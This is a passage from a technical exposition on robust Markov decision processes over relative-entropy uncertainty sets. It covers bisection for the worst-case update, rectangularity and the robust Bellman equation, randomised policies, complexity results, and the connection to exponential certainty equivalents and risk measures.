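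The better-known conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is roughly the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases. Its adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. Since log(q(x)/p(x)) then never exceeds −log α, neither does the relative entropy, and the KL ball contains every distribution that the CVaR adversary could choose. EVaR is therefore at least as pessimistic as CVaR. At α = 0.905, the CVaR adversary can raise the probability of the bad state only to 0.111, which gives an expectation of 8.89, compared with 7.43 under EVaR.

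Improving an outcome outside the tail leaves CVaR unchanged, whereas improving any outcome with positive probability improves EVaR, provided that the worst outcome has probability below α (Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti call this strict monotonicity). In the planning problem, this condition means that δ is below the collapse threshold. Raising the value of any successor state with positive probability then raises the robust expectation, although the rise may be small.

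### Bisection

The derivative of the dual objective with respect to λ is

D(q_λ‖p) − δ.

Since the relative entropy falls as λ rises, the objective is concave, and the sign of the derivative shows on which side the maximum lies. If the tilted distribution uses more than the allowance, λ is too low. If it uses less, λ is too high. The algorithm that follows from this is simple:

1. If δ ≥ log(1/p(worst)), return the lowest successor value.
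2. Otherwise, search between 0 and (max V − min V)/δ. Above that upper limit, λδ exceeds the whole spread of values, and the lower bound is worse than the one at λ = 0.
3. Try the midpoint, compute D(q_λ‖p), and keep the half that contains the maximum.
4. Repeat until the interval is short enough, then evaluate the dual objective.

In the example, the search starts with the interval from 0 to 100 and tests 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25, 9.375, 7.81 and 8.59. At the seventh value, the dual objective is 7.4307, which is within 0.001 of the exact value, 7.4313.

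Each trial needs one pass through the successors. Iyengar's Lemma 4 bounds the number of trials needed for an error of at most ε by

log₂( Δ max{δ, |δ − log(1/p(worst))|} / (2εδ) ),

rounded up, where Δ is the spread of the successor values. The bound comes from multiplying half the length of the remaining interval by the steepest possible slope of the objective. For the example, with ε = 0.001, it gives 17 trials, ten more than the search needed. A tenfold improvement in accuracy adds three or four trials. So does a tenfold reduction in δ when δ is well below the threshold. The number of successors does not enter the formula at all, so it affects only the length of each pass.

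Each pass can skip successors with zero nominal probability. In a queue that gains or loses no more than one customer per step, each pass then evaluates at most three exponentials, however many states the queue has.

It helps to subtract the lowest value from V before taking exponentials and add it back at the end, which leaves the answer unchanged. Without this step, a value of 1,000 and a λ of 1 would require exp(−1000), which ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero, and the logarithm would then fail. Iyengar's version avoids the problem by rescaling the values to run from 0 to 1.

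Value iteration also requires inner solutions accurate enough that their errors do not build up across periods. Nilim and El Ghaoui solve each inner problem to a tolerance of (1 − γ)ε/(2γ), where ε is now the error allowed in the final policy. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the tolerance is about 0.0006. The number of sweeps through the states grows like log(1/ε), as in ordinary value iteration, and the bisection within each update multiplies the total work by another factor of log(1/ε).

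Nilim and El Ghaoui conclude that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost". This is a fair description of how computing time grows with the size of the problem. But a factor of 10 or 20 per update is still noticeable in a program that runs for hours, and each bisection trial computes exponentials, while the ordinary update only multiplies and adds.

The formula also assumes that the planner knows p. A learner with only samples must estimate the expectation inside the logarithm, which introduces a bias that bisection does not remove.

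### Measured run times

Iyengar timed robust and ordinary value iteration on randomly generated problems with 500 states, 10 actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Both versions took just over 150 iterations. The robust version ran for 8.2 to 8.9 seconds, depending on the size of the uncertainty set, nearly twice as long as the ordinary version's 4.7 or so. Robust policy iteration took about 60% longer than ordinary policy iteration.

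These timings are for the chi-square approximation, not for the KL ball, which is the paper's main uncertainty set. The chi-square problem can be solved exactly by sorting the successor values once and making a single pass over them, with no exponentials. The factor of two is therefore weak evidence about the computation time for relative entropy.

Nor does the factor stay at two. In a second set of experiments Iyengar varied the number of states:

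| States | Ordinary value iteration | Robust value iteration | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3.8 s | 5.4 s | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 33.3 s | 84.0 s | 2.5 |
| 2,000 | 136.4 s | 649.5 s | 4.8 |

Sorting should add at most a factor proportional to the logarithm of the number of states, which grows by 27% from 400 to 2,000 states, but the measured ratio of run times more than tripled. Iyengar noticed that the run times were approaching the predicted upper limit, called the results preliminary and said that both programs, written in MATLAB, needed optimising. At 200 states the robust version was faster, which supports that caution.

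Later work has focused on the harder case in which all actions in a state share one relative-entropy budget. The adversary must then divide the budget among the actions, so a separate bisection for each action no longer suffices. Earlier fast methods do not carry over. *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs* (2018), for instance, tracks the adversary's best response as the uncertainty set grows, but it relies on sets with flat faces, and the boundary of a KL ball is curved.

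Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2022), in *Robust φ-Divergence MDPs*, turn the question around. They fix a target β for the expected value and ask how little relative entropy the adversary needs to reach it:

max over a ≥ 0 of { −aβ − log E_p[ exp(−aV) ] }.

Here a plays the role of 1/λ. In the running example, lowering the expectation to 7.43 takes 0.1 units of relative entropy, and lowering it to 5 takes 0.51. The algorithm adds up these amounts over all the actions. If the total exceeds the budget, the adversary cannot bring every action's expectation down to β, so the algorithm raises β. Otherwise it lowers β. This outer bisection finds the smallest β for which the budget suffices.

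Ho and colleagues timed one Bellman update with relative-entropy sets using their C++ program, the commercial solver MOSEK, and a recent first-order method, which improves an approximate solution in small gradient steps. They averaged the times over 50 random problems.

| States and actions (each) | MOSEK | First-order method, fifth iteration | Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 s | 0.49 s | 0.02 s |
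| 200 | 46.0 s | 1.96 s | 0.08 s |
| 300 | 215.9 s | 4.28 s | 0.18 s |

At 300 states and actions, their method was about 1,200 times faster than MOSEK. It was about 8 times faster than the first-order method at the third iteration and 21 to 24 times faster at the fifth. The gap widens because the computation required for a first-order update grows with the square of the iteration number.

The comparison shows that a general-purpose solver is a poor choice for these problems. It does not show how much slower a relative-entropy update is than an ordinary Bellman update, because Ho and colleagues did not time the ordinary update on the same problems. The other set of experiments does not measure this slowdown either. The theoretical overhead is small, though, and bisection makes the KL ball practical for problems with hundreds of states.

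## Rectangularity and the robust Bellman equation

Bisection finds the worst distribution for one state and one action. But a plan involves many states, and the adversary may face trade-offs between them, because a model that hurts the planner in one state may help in another. Rectangularity rules out these trade-offs by assuming that the adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choices in other states. The planner can then solve the robust problem one state at a time.

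### Two forms of rectangularity

Let 𝒰(s, a) be the set of next-state distributions that the adversary can choose from when the planner takes action a in state s. The uncertainty set is state-action rectangular if it contains every combination of these choices:

𝒰 = { q : q(·|s, a) is in 𝒰(s, a) for every s and a }.

The name comes from the rectangle, where each coordinate has its own interval. In a disc, a large value of one coordinate limits the other. KL balls with a separate radius for each state and action, as in the machine example, form a state-action rectangular set.

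A state-rectangular set allows links between the actions in a state but not between states. In each state s, the adversary picks the distributions for all actions together from a set 𝒰(s). With relative entropy, the usual version is a shared budget:

𝒰(s) = { (q_a) : Σ D(q_a‖p_a) ≤ δ }, with the sum running over actions a.

Every state-action rectangular set is also state-rectangular, but not the reverse. A set with a single budget for all states is neither.

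*On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2023) uses an inventory problem to show the difference between state-action and state rectangularity. Tomorrow's stock depends on today's stock, the order and a random demand. With a state-action rectangular set, the adversary can make demand low after a large order and high after a small one, as though the customers had seen the order. A state-rectangular set can rule this out by requiring the same demand distribution for every order. State-action rectangularity is more natural for a self-driving car at a junction, because turning left and turning right lead to different streets, and one can infer little about the traffic on one street from the traffic on the other.

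### The equation and its proof

For a state-action rectangular set, the robust Bellman equation is

v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ min over q in 𝒰(s, a) of Σ q(s′) v(s′) ].

The robust Bellman equation differs from the ordinary one only in the inner minimum, which is the worst-case expectation from the previous section. Iyengar proves that the equation has exactly one bounded solution, that this solution is the robust value, and that deterministic stationary policies, which depend only on the current state, come arbitrarily close to attaining it. His proof allows infinitely many states and actions. When both are finite and the uncertainty sets are closed, as KL balls are, the proof is shorter and some policy attains the value exactly.

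The product structure first allows the minimum to pass inside the sum. Suppose that the adversary chooses q₀ for the first transition and q₁ for everything after it, and let W(s₁, q₁) be the planner's expected reward from state s₁ onwards. Then

min over q₀ and q₁ of Σ q₀(s₁) W(s₁, q₁) = min over q₀ of Σ q₀(s₁) [ min over q₁ of W(s₁, q₁) ].

For any uncertainty set, the left side is at least as large as the right, because the weights q₀(s₁) are nonnegative and no W(s₁, q₁) is below its minimum. Equality requires a single q₁ that is worst in every state s₁ and remains available whatever q₀ is. A rectangular set always contains one. Shapiro's *Rectangular sets of probability measures* defines rectangularity by this equality. When the equality fails, solving backwards period by period gives only a lower bound on the robust value.

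To show that repeated updating converges, let Tv be the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and suppose that two guesses u and v differ by at most c in every state. Then E_q[u] and E_q[v] differ by at most c for every q, and so do their minima over 𝒰(s, a). Multiplying by γ reduces this bound to γc, and taking the maximum over actions cannot increase it, so Tu and Tv differ by at most γc. T is therefore a contraction, which means it has exactly one fixed point v\*, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting guess. The factor γ is the same as in the ordinary problem, which explains why robust and ordinary value iteration needed almost equal numbers of iterations in Iyengar's timings.

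It remains to show that v\* is the robust value. Let π\*(s) be a maximising action in each state. Whatever distribution q the adversary picks,

r(s, π\*(s)) + γ E_q[v\*] ≥ v\*(s).

Applying this inequality n times shows that the expected reward over n periods, plus γⁿ times the expected value of v\* at the end, is at least v\*(s). The last term vanishes as n grows, so π\* guarantees v\*, even against an adversary that changes its choice every period.

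No policy can guarantee more than v\*. Let q\*(·|s, a) be the minimising distribution for each state and action. Because the set is rectangular, these distributions together form a model in 𝒰. Under q\*, the robust Bellman equation becomes the ordinary one, so v\* is the optimal value of an ordinary Markov decision process. No policy achieves a value above v\* in that process, even if it randomises or depends on the whole history.

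In the machine example, the broken state offers no choice, so there are only two deterministic stationary policies, and the earlier comparison of 70.5 for gentle running with 69.0 for hard running was enough to find the best policy. The equation confirms this, since with v(working) = 70.5, the bracket is 70.5 for gentle running and 70.3 for running hard once and then returning to gentle running.

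### The order of play

In many games, the player who moves second has an advantage. The proof shows that there is no such advantage here. The planner can announce π\* and be sure of at least v\*, while the adversary can announce q\* and be sure of conceding no more than v\*. Therefore

max over π, min over q = min over q, max over π.

Nilim and El Ghaoui state this duality result for finite and discounted infinite horizons. They conclude that it makes no difference whether the planner or the adversary moves first, or whether they take turns. The adversary loses nothing by moving first because it can commit to a separate response to every action.

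Iyengar criticized Nilim and El Ghaoui's first technical report, from 2002, for presenting the recursion without proving that any policy achieves its solution or discussing how the adversary's choices fit together over time. He also noted that their version matched his only for convex sets, a condition that excludes a finite list of candidate models.

Their later conference paper states the duality theorem and refers to a 2004 report for the proof, but it leaves part of the objection unanswered. The paper lets the adversary choose independently across periods and actions but does not say that the adversary can also do so across states, which the recursion assumes by giving each state its own set. Suppose a fair coin sends the planner to state A or state B, and the probability of losing 1 is x in A and 1 − x in B, for some x between 0 and 1. The expected loss is 0.5 for every x, but the recursion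 uses x = 1 in A and x = 0 in B, so it returns a loss of 1. The likelihood region for a whole transition matrix also links the states, so for that set the recursion gives a valid bound but not the exact robust value.

### An urn with 30 red balls

Iyengar warned that rectangularity is not always appropriate. His example is an urn with 90 balls, 30 of them red and the other 60 blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, tells the planner whether it is green, and later reveals its colour.

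Let α be the share of blue balls, and suppose that the planner knows only that it lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The probability of hearing "not green" is 1/3 + α. After that, the probability of red is

(1/3) / (1/3 + α).

Multiplying the two gives 1/3 for every α, as it must.

A rectangular set allows a different α at each stage. The first probability then ranges from 0.433 to 0.833 and the second from 0.4 to 0.769, so the probability of red ranges from 0.17 to 0.64. The lower bound of 0.17 requires the urn to contain 9 blue balls when the planner learns whether the ball is green, but 45 when the planner learns its colour.

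This can lead to a bad decision. For example, a bet that pays 1 if the ball is red is worth 0.33 whatever the urn contains, but the robust recursion gives it a value of 0.17, so the planner would prefer a certain payment of 0.25.

The recursion fails on the urn example because one unknown number governs both stages. Iyengar considers rectangularity often appropriate over a finite horizon, where the sources of ambiguity in different periods are typically independent. Transition rows estimated from separate counts are closer to being independent, since one can infer little about the error in one row from the error in another. Even then, the earlier objection to interval models also applies to whole rows, because they can all take their least favourable values at once.

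### Fixed and changing adversaries

Over an infinite horizon, the system returns to the same states repeatedly. Iyengar's rectangularity assumption lets the adversary choose a new distribution from 𝒰(s, a) on every visit, which he calls the dynamic model. In his static model, the distribution is unknown but the same on every visit, which better describes estimation error. The appropriate model can depend on the time scale. Road conditions may well have changed by the time a driver returns to a junction, but packets in a data network return so quickly that the unknown delays are probably still the same.

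Iyengar's Lemma 3 states that the two models give the same value for a stationary policy. Grand-Clément's intuitive explanation is that, once the planner's policy is fixed, the adversary faces its own Markov decision process with the same states. Its actions are the available transition distributions, and its reward is the negative of the planner's. Such a process has an optimal policy that makes the same choice every time it visits a state, so the adversary gains nothing by varying its choices between visits.

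With a finite horizon, the worst distribution may depend on how much time is left, so an adversary that can change the distribution over time can do more damage than one that must keep it fixed. Nilim and El Ghaoui show that this difference shrinks geometrically, at rate γ, as the horizon grows.

For state-action rectangular sets, a planner cannot raise the guaranteed value by learning which model a fixed adversary has chosen. The worst-case model q\* is itself fixed, and no policy earns more than v\* against it, even if the planner learns it exactly. Wang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for every combination of memory that they consider. Iyengar wrote that stationary policies are not optimal in the static model because the planner could learn the adversary's choice and exploit it, but this is wrong as a claim about the guaranteed value.

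Learning can still help when the true model is milder than the worst case. If hard running really breaks the machine with probability 0.3, a planner who tries it for long enough will learn this and can then switch to a mode worth 78.7 instead of 73.4. The max-min objective does not count that gain. This limitation matters most when the planner will keep collecting data.

### Why the best policy may randomise

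State-rectangular sets can change the form of the best policy. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the planner repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward −1, but the planner does not know which is which. The system then returns to the start.

With γ = 0.9, always finding the good state is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.74. If the set is state-action rectangular, the adversary can put the bad state behind both doors, so every policy has a robust value of −4.74. Now suppose the set is state-rectangular and contains only the two models with one good door and all their mixtures. A planner who always picks the same door still gets −4.74, because the adversary puts the bad state behind that door. Tossing a fair coin each time guarantees an expected value of zero.

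Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem first showed that all optimal policies may randomise in this setting. The Bellman equation therefore has to maximise over probabilities π(a) instead of single actions:

v(s) = max over π, min over (q_a) in 𝒰(s), of Σ π(a) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ q_a(s′) v(s′) ].

In the state-action case, the adversary could choose a response to each action separately, but here it needs a joint choice that works against every randomisation over actions. If 𝒰(s) is convex and closed, such a choice exists by the minimax theorem, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

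For a shared relative-entropy budget, the update has a single multiplier λ for all actions in the state. Applying the Donsker–Varadhan identity to each action turns the minimum over (q_a) into

max over λ ≥ 0 of { Σ [ π(a) r(s, a) − λ log E_{p_a}[ exp(−γ π(a) v/λ) ] ] − λδ }, with the sum running over actions.

The exponent now contains π(a), so the adversary tilts the distribution only slightly for a rarely used action, where using relative entropy does the planner little harm. By randomising, the planner makes the adversary divide its relative-entropy budget among more actions.

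For example, suppose the earlier action, which leads to a value of 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, has two identical copies that share a budget of 0.1, without rewards or discounting. If the planner always uses the same copy, the adversary allocates the whole budget to it, and the worst-case expectation is 7.43. If the planner chooses between the copies by tossing a fair coin, the adversary does best by allocating 0.05 to each, and the worst-case expectation rises to 7.93.

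The order of play again makes no difference, so the value of the update is also the smallest number u for which the adversary can keep the values of all actions at or below u simultaneously. Ho and colleagues find this number with their outer bisection.

The example also shows a weakness of the shared budget. With ten identical copies of an action, the worst case rises to 8.55, although duplicating the action does not reduce the actual risk. A planner who uses a shared budget should check that the actions are distinct and that their estimation errors are separate.

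Randomised policies also have practical drawbacks. Grand-Clément points out that they delegate part of the decision to a random number generator, which is hard to explain to practitioners. Wang and colleagues add that assigning medical treatments at random is often neither legal nor ethical. An optimal policy can also be hard to write down exactly, because its probabilities can be irrational. In Grand-Clément's example with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 1/2, the optimal probability of one action is √3 − 1, or about 0.732.

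### Which pairings admit a Bellman equation

In the door example, the Bellman equation restricted to deterministic actions gives −4.74. If the adversary is fixed, a planner who does not randomise can do better by alternating between the doors, which guarantees about −0.50 because every loss is followed by a gain. The restricted equation therefore does not describe this planner's problem.

Wang and colleagues work out when such mismatches occur across 36 cases, which differ in each player's memory, the type of uncertainty set and the planner's freedom to randomise. A history-dependent player can use everything that has happened so far, a Markov player only the current state and date, and a time-homogeneous player only the current state.

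The Bellman equation gives the correct value whenever the adversary has at least as much memory as the planner. This covers six of the nine memory pairings in every setting. The other three depend on the uncertainty set and on whether the planner may randomise:

| Uncertainty set | Planner's actions | History-dependent planner, Markov adversary | History-dependent planner, time-homogeneous adversary | Markov planner, time-homogeneous adversary |
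|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-action rectangular | either | valid | valid | valid |
| State-rectangular, convex | randomised | valid | valid | valid |
| State-rectangular, not convex | randomised | valid | can fail | can fail |
| State-rectangular, convex or not | deterministic | can fail | can fail | can fail |

The failures occur when the planner can exploit a regularity in the adversary's behaviour. Suppose that exactly one of the doors is good, that it stays the same forever, and that the adversary cannot mix the two models. The planner then picks a door at random, sees where it leads and chooses correctly from then on. The first choice earns zero on average and all later ones earn 1, for a total of

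γ³/(1 − γ²) = 3.84.

The Bellman equation gives zero. If mixtures are allowed, the adversary can fix the probability of the good state at one half for both doors, so there is nothing to learn and the equation is correct again.

A planner can sometimes exploit a fixed adversary without observing its choices. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, the Bellman value is 1, but a planner can guarantee 1.2 by following a schedule set in advance. The schedule starts with one action, switches to the other in the next period and randomises after that.

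KL balls and the sets defined by a shared relative-entropy budget are convex. The Bellman equation is therefore valid for every pairing in the table when the radii are separate, and valid under a shared budget as long as the planner may randomise. Non-convex sets arise when the planner has a short list of candidate models or when a calibration method produces a union of convex sets.

For a fixed adversary and a non-convex state-rectangular set, Wang and colleagues propose a policy that explores first and then exploits. It repeatedly tries every action in every state, estimates the transition probabilities and solves the resulting ordinary Markov decision process. Exploration lasts about 1/√(1 − γ) periods, which is 100 periods when γ is 0.9999 and the effective horizon is 10,000. The average loss per period relative to the best possible policy tends to zero as γ approaches one. This result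 requires that, under every model in the set, the planner can travel between any two states within a bounded expected time. Such exploration may be disastrous if one wrong action can destroy the machine.

Wang and colleagues recommend a history-dependent adversary when the real environment contains variables that the planner cannot observe, because the environment's behaviour then appears to depend on the past even if the full system is Markov. A history-dependent adversary also guarantees a valid Bellman equation in all their settings, but it is more pessimistic when the uncertainty set is not convex or the planner cannot randomise.

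### When states share a constraint

Without rectangularity, the robust problem can be hard even if the planner has no decisions to make. Grand-Clément presents a proof, adapted from Goh and coauthors, that uses the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every node exactly once and returns to its start. No known algorithm solves this problem in time polynomial in the size of the graph.

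In the proof, each node of a graph is a state, and the planner has a single action. The planner earns 1 on each visit to the starting state and 0 elsewhere. The adversary chooses transition probabilities along the edges of the graph. As usual, the probabilities leaving each state must sum to one. The probabilities entering each state must also sum to one, which links the adversary's choices at different states.

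Because of this condition, the system spends equal time in all the states that it keeps visiting, so the average time between visits to the start is at most n. Discounting makes irregular returns worth more than regular ones with the same average, so the planner's value is at least

1/(1 − γⁿ).

The adversary can reach this minimum only if every return takes exactly n steps, which requires the graph to have a Hamiltonian cycle. An efficient method for evaluating a fixed policy against every such set would therefore solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem efficiently.

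With general uncertainty sets, the best policy may also depend on the history, and the best policy for a random starting state may differ from the best policy for each starting state separately.

These results describe the worst instances, which may not resemble a small ball around an estimated model. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes this point about a related hardness proof based on integer programming. That proof needs an uncertainty set in which two models can differ by 2S in total absolute probability, where S is the number of states. Two distributions can differ by at most 2, so the adversary must be able to replace every row completely. A small ball with one constraint for the whole model is more like a knapsack problem with a small budget, which is much easier. This comparison is informal, but it suggests that some non-rectangular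 problems may be tractable.

However, even very limited uncertainty can make a problem hard. In their "Lightning Does Not Strike Twice" model, Mannor, Mebel and Xu limited the number of states whose parameters can deviate from their nominal values. They showed how to compute optimal randomised policies efficiently when only the rewards are uncertain, but Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) found that computing an optimal deterministic policy is NP-hard even if only one terminal reward can deviate.

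The best-known tractable exception is a factor model. Each transition distribution is a weighted average of a few underlying distributions,

q(·|s, a) = Σ u_i(s, a) w_i,

where the weights u_i(s, a) are known and the adversary chooses each factor w_i from its own set. A hospital might, for example, model every patient's progress as a mixture of a few typical disease courses, with the mixture depending on the patient's condition and treatment. Changing one factor affects many states, so the set is generally not rectangular in either sense. Factor sets of this kind are called r-rectangular.

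Dynamic programming nevertheless works, because

E_q[v] = Σ u_i(s, a) E_{w_i}[v].

The weights are nonnegative, so the w_i that minimises E_{w_i}[v] is worst for every state and action at once. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), by Goyal and Grand-Clément, proves that the order of play does not matter for these sets and that a deterministic policy is optimal. The argument fails if rewards depend on the next state in ways that differ between states, since different states may then have different worst factors. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) introduces the name "simultaneous solvability" for the general property that one model in the set is worst in all states at once.

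In *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2025) use this idea to prove that, for a convex, closed uncertainty set, the worst-case Bellman equation correctly evaluates every stationary policy for all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions exactly when the set is state-rectangular. Iyengar had asserted that the recursion is valid only under rectangularity. The theorem makes such a claim precise, using the weaker, state-level form of the assumption.

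If rewards depend only on the current state and action, as in the machine example, more sets qualify, including r-rectangular ones. But Grand-Clément and colleagues show that the robust value is then the same as for the smallest state-rectangular set containing the original, and they conclude that "non-rectangularity appears useless" in these models. A factor model may still be worthwhile because it has fewer parameters to estimate, but its links between states do not make the plan less pessimistic than the state-rectangular set would. Using those links to reduce pessimism requires a method other than the standard Bellman equation, and Grand-Clément and colleagues suggest gradient-based methods as a next step.

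Some complexity questions remain open for robust Markov decision processes in general. Suilen (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, studies the threshold problem of deciding whether the robust value reaches a given number. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would yield one for parity games, a class of two-player games on graphs, and whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time is a long-standing open question. Robust value iteration does not run in polynomial time, even for rectangular sets, because the number of sweeps grows like 1/(1 − γ). For example, a discount factor of 0.999999999 has only nine decimal places but requires billions of sweeps.

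## When the robust update becomes an exponential certainty equivalent

Each robust Bellman update over a KL ball includes a search for the best multiplier λ. The planner can avoid the search by fixing λ in advance. The adversary may then choose any next-state distribution q but pays λD(q‖p) for it. By the Donsker–Varadhan identity, the Bellman equation becomes

v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ ( −λ log E_p[ exp(−v/λ) ] ) ],

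where the expectation is over next states under the nominal probabilities p(·|s, a).

The term in round brackets is the exponential certainty equivalent of v. It is the guaranteed amount that a person with utility function −exp(−v/λ) would accept in exchange for the uncertain value of the next state. The equation can therefore describe either a planner who trusts the nominal model but dislikes risk, or one who cares only about the mean but doubts the model.

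For a ball of fixed radius δ, the equivalence holds only at the extremes. Otherwise, the robust expectation is still an exponential certainty equivalent minus λδ, but the best λ depends on the state, the action and the current value function, so no single λ reproduces the update. At δ = 0, the update uses the ordinary mean, which is the limit for large λ. When δ is above the collapse threshold everywhere, the update uses the lowest successor value, which is the limit as λ falls to zero.

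### Raising the stakes

In the running example, with values of 10 and 0 at probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the best λ for δ = 0.1 was 8.81. The exponential certainty equivalent was 8.31, or 7.43 after subtracting λδ. In the next table, the values change while δ stays fixed for the ball and λ stays fixed for the penalty.

| Successor values | Ball, δ = 0.1 | Penalty, λ = 8.81 | Probability of the bad state under the penalty | Relative entropy under the penalty |
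|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.111 | 0.0006 |
| 10 and 0 | 7.43 | 8.31 | 0.257 | 0.100 |
| 100 and 0 | 74.3 | 20.3 | 0.9999 | 2.30 |

The worst-case expectation over a ball is positively homogeneous, which means that multiplying every value by c > 0 multiplies the result by c. The ball contains the same distributions whatever the values are. The exponential form instead satisfies

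−λ log E_p[ exp(−cV/λ) ] = c · ( −(λ/c) log E_p[ exp(−V/(λ/c)) ] ).

Multiplying the stakes by ten has the same effect as dividing λ by ten and multiplying the result by ten. The adversary can do ten times as much damage for the same relative-entropy penalty, so it departs much further from the nominal model.

The value 20.3 is λ log 10, the relative-entropy penalty for making the bad state certain. In general, the exponential certainty equivalent exceeds the lowest successor value by at most λ log(1/p(worst)), where p(worst) is the nominal probability of that value. Raising the good state's value from 100 to a million would therefore leave the action's value at 20.3.

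This can reverse a decision. Suppose another action leads to a state worth 8 for certain. At λ = 8.81 the planner prefers the uncertain action, which is worth 8.31. If all values are ten times as large, the planner prefers the certain 80 to 20.3. With the ball, the planner takes the certain amount in both cases. *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) gives this dependence on scale as the reason practitioners rarely use the exponential criterion: a planner may rank two options one way in dollars and the other way in cents. Changing units causes no reversal if the planner also converts λ, which is itself an amount of money. But no conversion helps when the stakes differ between states of the same problem.

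### One λ for many states

In the machine example, both modes lead to the same two states, working and broken. Even so, with a radius of 0.087 for each mode, the best λ is about 8.1 for running hard and 6.4 for running gently. The best λ for each mode also changes between sweeps of value iteration, as the gap between the two states' values changes.

If the planner fixes one λ for the whole problem, running hard is better at every λ. At λ = 8.81, running hard has a value of 73.7 and running gently 70.8. At λ = 1, the values are 58.3 and 52.8. A single λ does not account for the factory having only a few weeks of data on hard running, which was the reason for giving it a larger radius. The planner can account for this by using a separate λ for each action. With λ = 5 for hard running and λ = 15 for gentle running, the values are 70.5 and 71.9, so the planner runs gently.

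The penalty and the ball can still be matched for a single value function. Let v be the value function that solves the fixed-penalty problem. For each state and action, there is a radius at which the ball's worst-case expectation of v equals the exponential certainty equivalent. In the running example this radius is 0.022, which lets the adversary raise the probability of the bad state to 0.169 and gives a value of 8.31. A radius of 0.1 would reproduce the penalised adversary's distribution, but with a value of 7.43. The ball problem with the matching radii also has solution v, because v is the unique solution of its Bellman equation. Every fixed-penalty plan is therefore also optimal for some collection of KL balls. However, the planner learns the radii only after solving the problem, and they change when the rewards change.

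As λ falls to zero, the penalized problem approaches worst-path planning, which the ball-constrained problem reaches at a finite radius. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023), a survey, credits Coraluppi and Marcus (1999) with connecting the exponential criterion to a minimax problem.

*Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Zhang, Hu and Li, 2023) compares the two approaches on a ring of 14 states. The planner moves left, moves right or stays, with probability α of overshooting by one state and the same probability of undershooting by one. At α = 0.01 and λ = 10, the best policy goes to the state with the largest reward, which lies in a high-risk zone. At λ = 1 it goes to a medium-risk zone, and if α rises to 0.15 it goes to the low-risk zone.

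Zhang and colleagues then computed each policy's worst-case value over KL balls of various radii. The penalty policies were about as robust as policies optimised for a ball, and sometimes more robust when the test ball was much larger than the one assumed in planning. They could do better only because the radii differed, since no policy can beat a ball-optimal policy at the radius it was optimised for. The experiment suggests that a fixed penalty is a reasonable substitute when nobody knows the right radius. It also takes less computation, because each update needs only one pass through the successors and no bisection.

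### Robust problems as risk-averse problems

Zhang and colleagues write the fixed-penalty problem as

max over π, min over q_0, q_1, … of E[ Σ γ^t ( r(s_t, a_t) + γλ D(q_t‖p) ) ],

where q_t is the adversary's transition model at date t. They call it a soft robust Markov decision process and allow penalties other than relative entropy. Their main theorem concerns convex risk measures, which are rules for valuing uncertain outcomes that never penalise an improvement, count a sure gain at face value and favour diversification. For every such rule, there is a penalty that makes the soft robust problem equivalent to applying the rule at each transition. The two problems then give the same value to every stationary policy and have the same optimal value. As with a ball, the adversary gains nothing by changing its model over time.

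A penalty of λ times relative entropy yields the exponential certainty equivalent. A penalty of zero inside the ball and infinity outside yields the negative of the entropic value-at-risk of −v, so a fixed ball also describes a form of risk aversion, but not the exponential one. The difference is again positive homogeneity, which is one of the axioms of coherence. As Kuhn and colleagues recount, Artzner and coauthors and Delbaen showed that a coherent risk measure is a worst-case expectation over a set of distributions, given a mild continuity condition. The exponential form is convex but not coherent, so it needs a penalty.

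Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, extend the connection to continuous states and unbounded costs. They start from a risk measure applied at each transition, prove that a stationary policy is optimal over an infinite horizon, and link the result to distributionally robust problems. In a companion paper, *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures*, they start from the robust problem with a finite horizon and show that, for special uncertainty sets, solving it amounts to minimising a coherent risk measure of the total cost.

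Randomised policies complicate the equivalence. Suppose one action always leads to a state worth 10, another always leads to a state worth 0, and the policy chooses each with probability 1/2. Zhang and colleagues average the two action values and get 5. Ruszczyński's older Markov risk measure also counts the random choice of action as a source of risk. In its exponential form with λ = 8.81, it gives 3.65.

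The two definitions agree for deterministic policies. They also have the same optimal value under the exponential form, because a randomised policy averages E_p[exp(−v/λ)] across actions, and an average is never below its smallest term. Zhang and colleagues warn that the optimal values can differ for some other risk measures, such as mean semideviation, or when the objective rewards randomness in the policy.

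### Two ways to discount

The Bellman equation at the start of this section applies the exponential certainty equivalent to one transition at a time, with the same λ in every period. The certainty equivalent rises when v rises, and adding a constant to v adds the same constant to the result, so the earlier contraction argument still applies. The equation therefore has one solution, and a stationary deterministic policy is optimal, as *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) also notes.

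Another approach is to apply the certainty equivalent once, to the whole discounted return. Write ρ_λ[X] for −λ log E[exp(−X/λ)], and let G be the discounted return from the next period onwards. Then

ρ_λ[ r + γG ] = r + γ ρ_{λ/γ}[ G ],

ρ_{λ/γ}[ G ] = ρ_{λ/γ}[ ρ_{λ/γ}[ G | s′ ] ].

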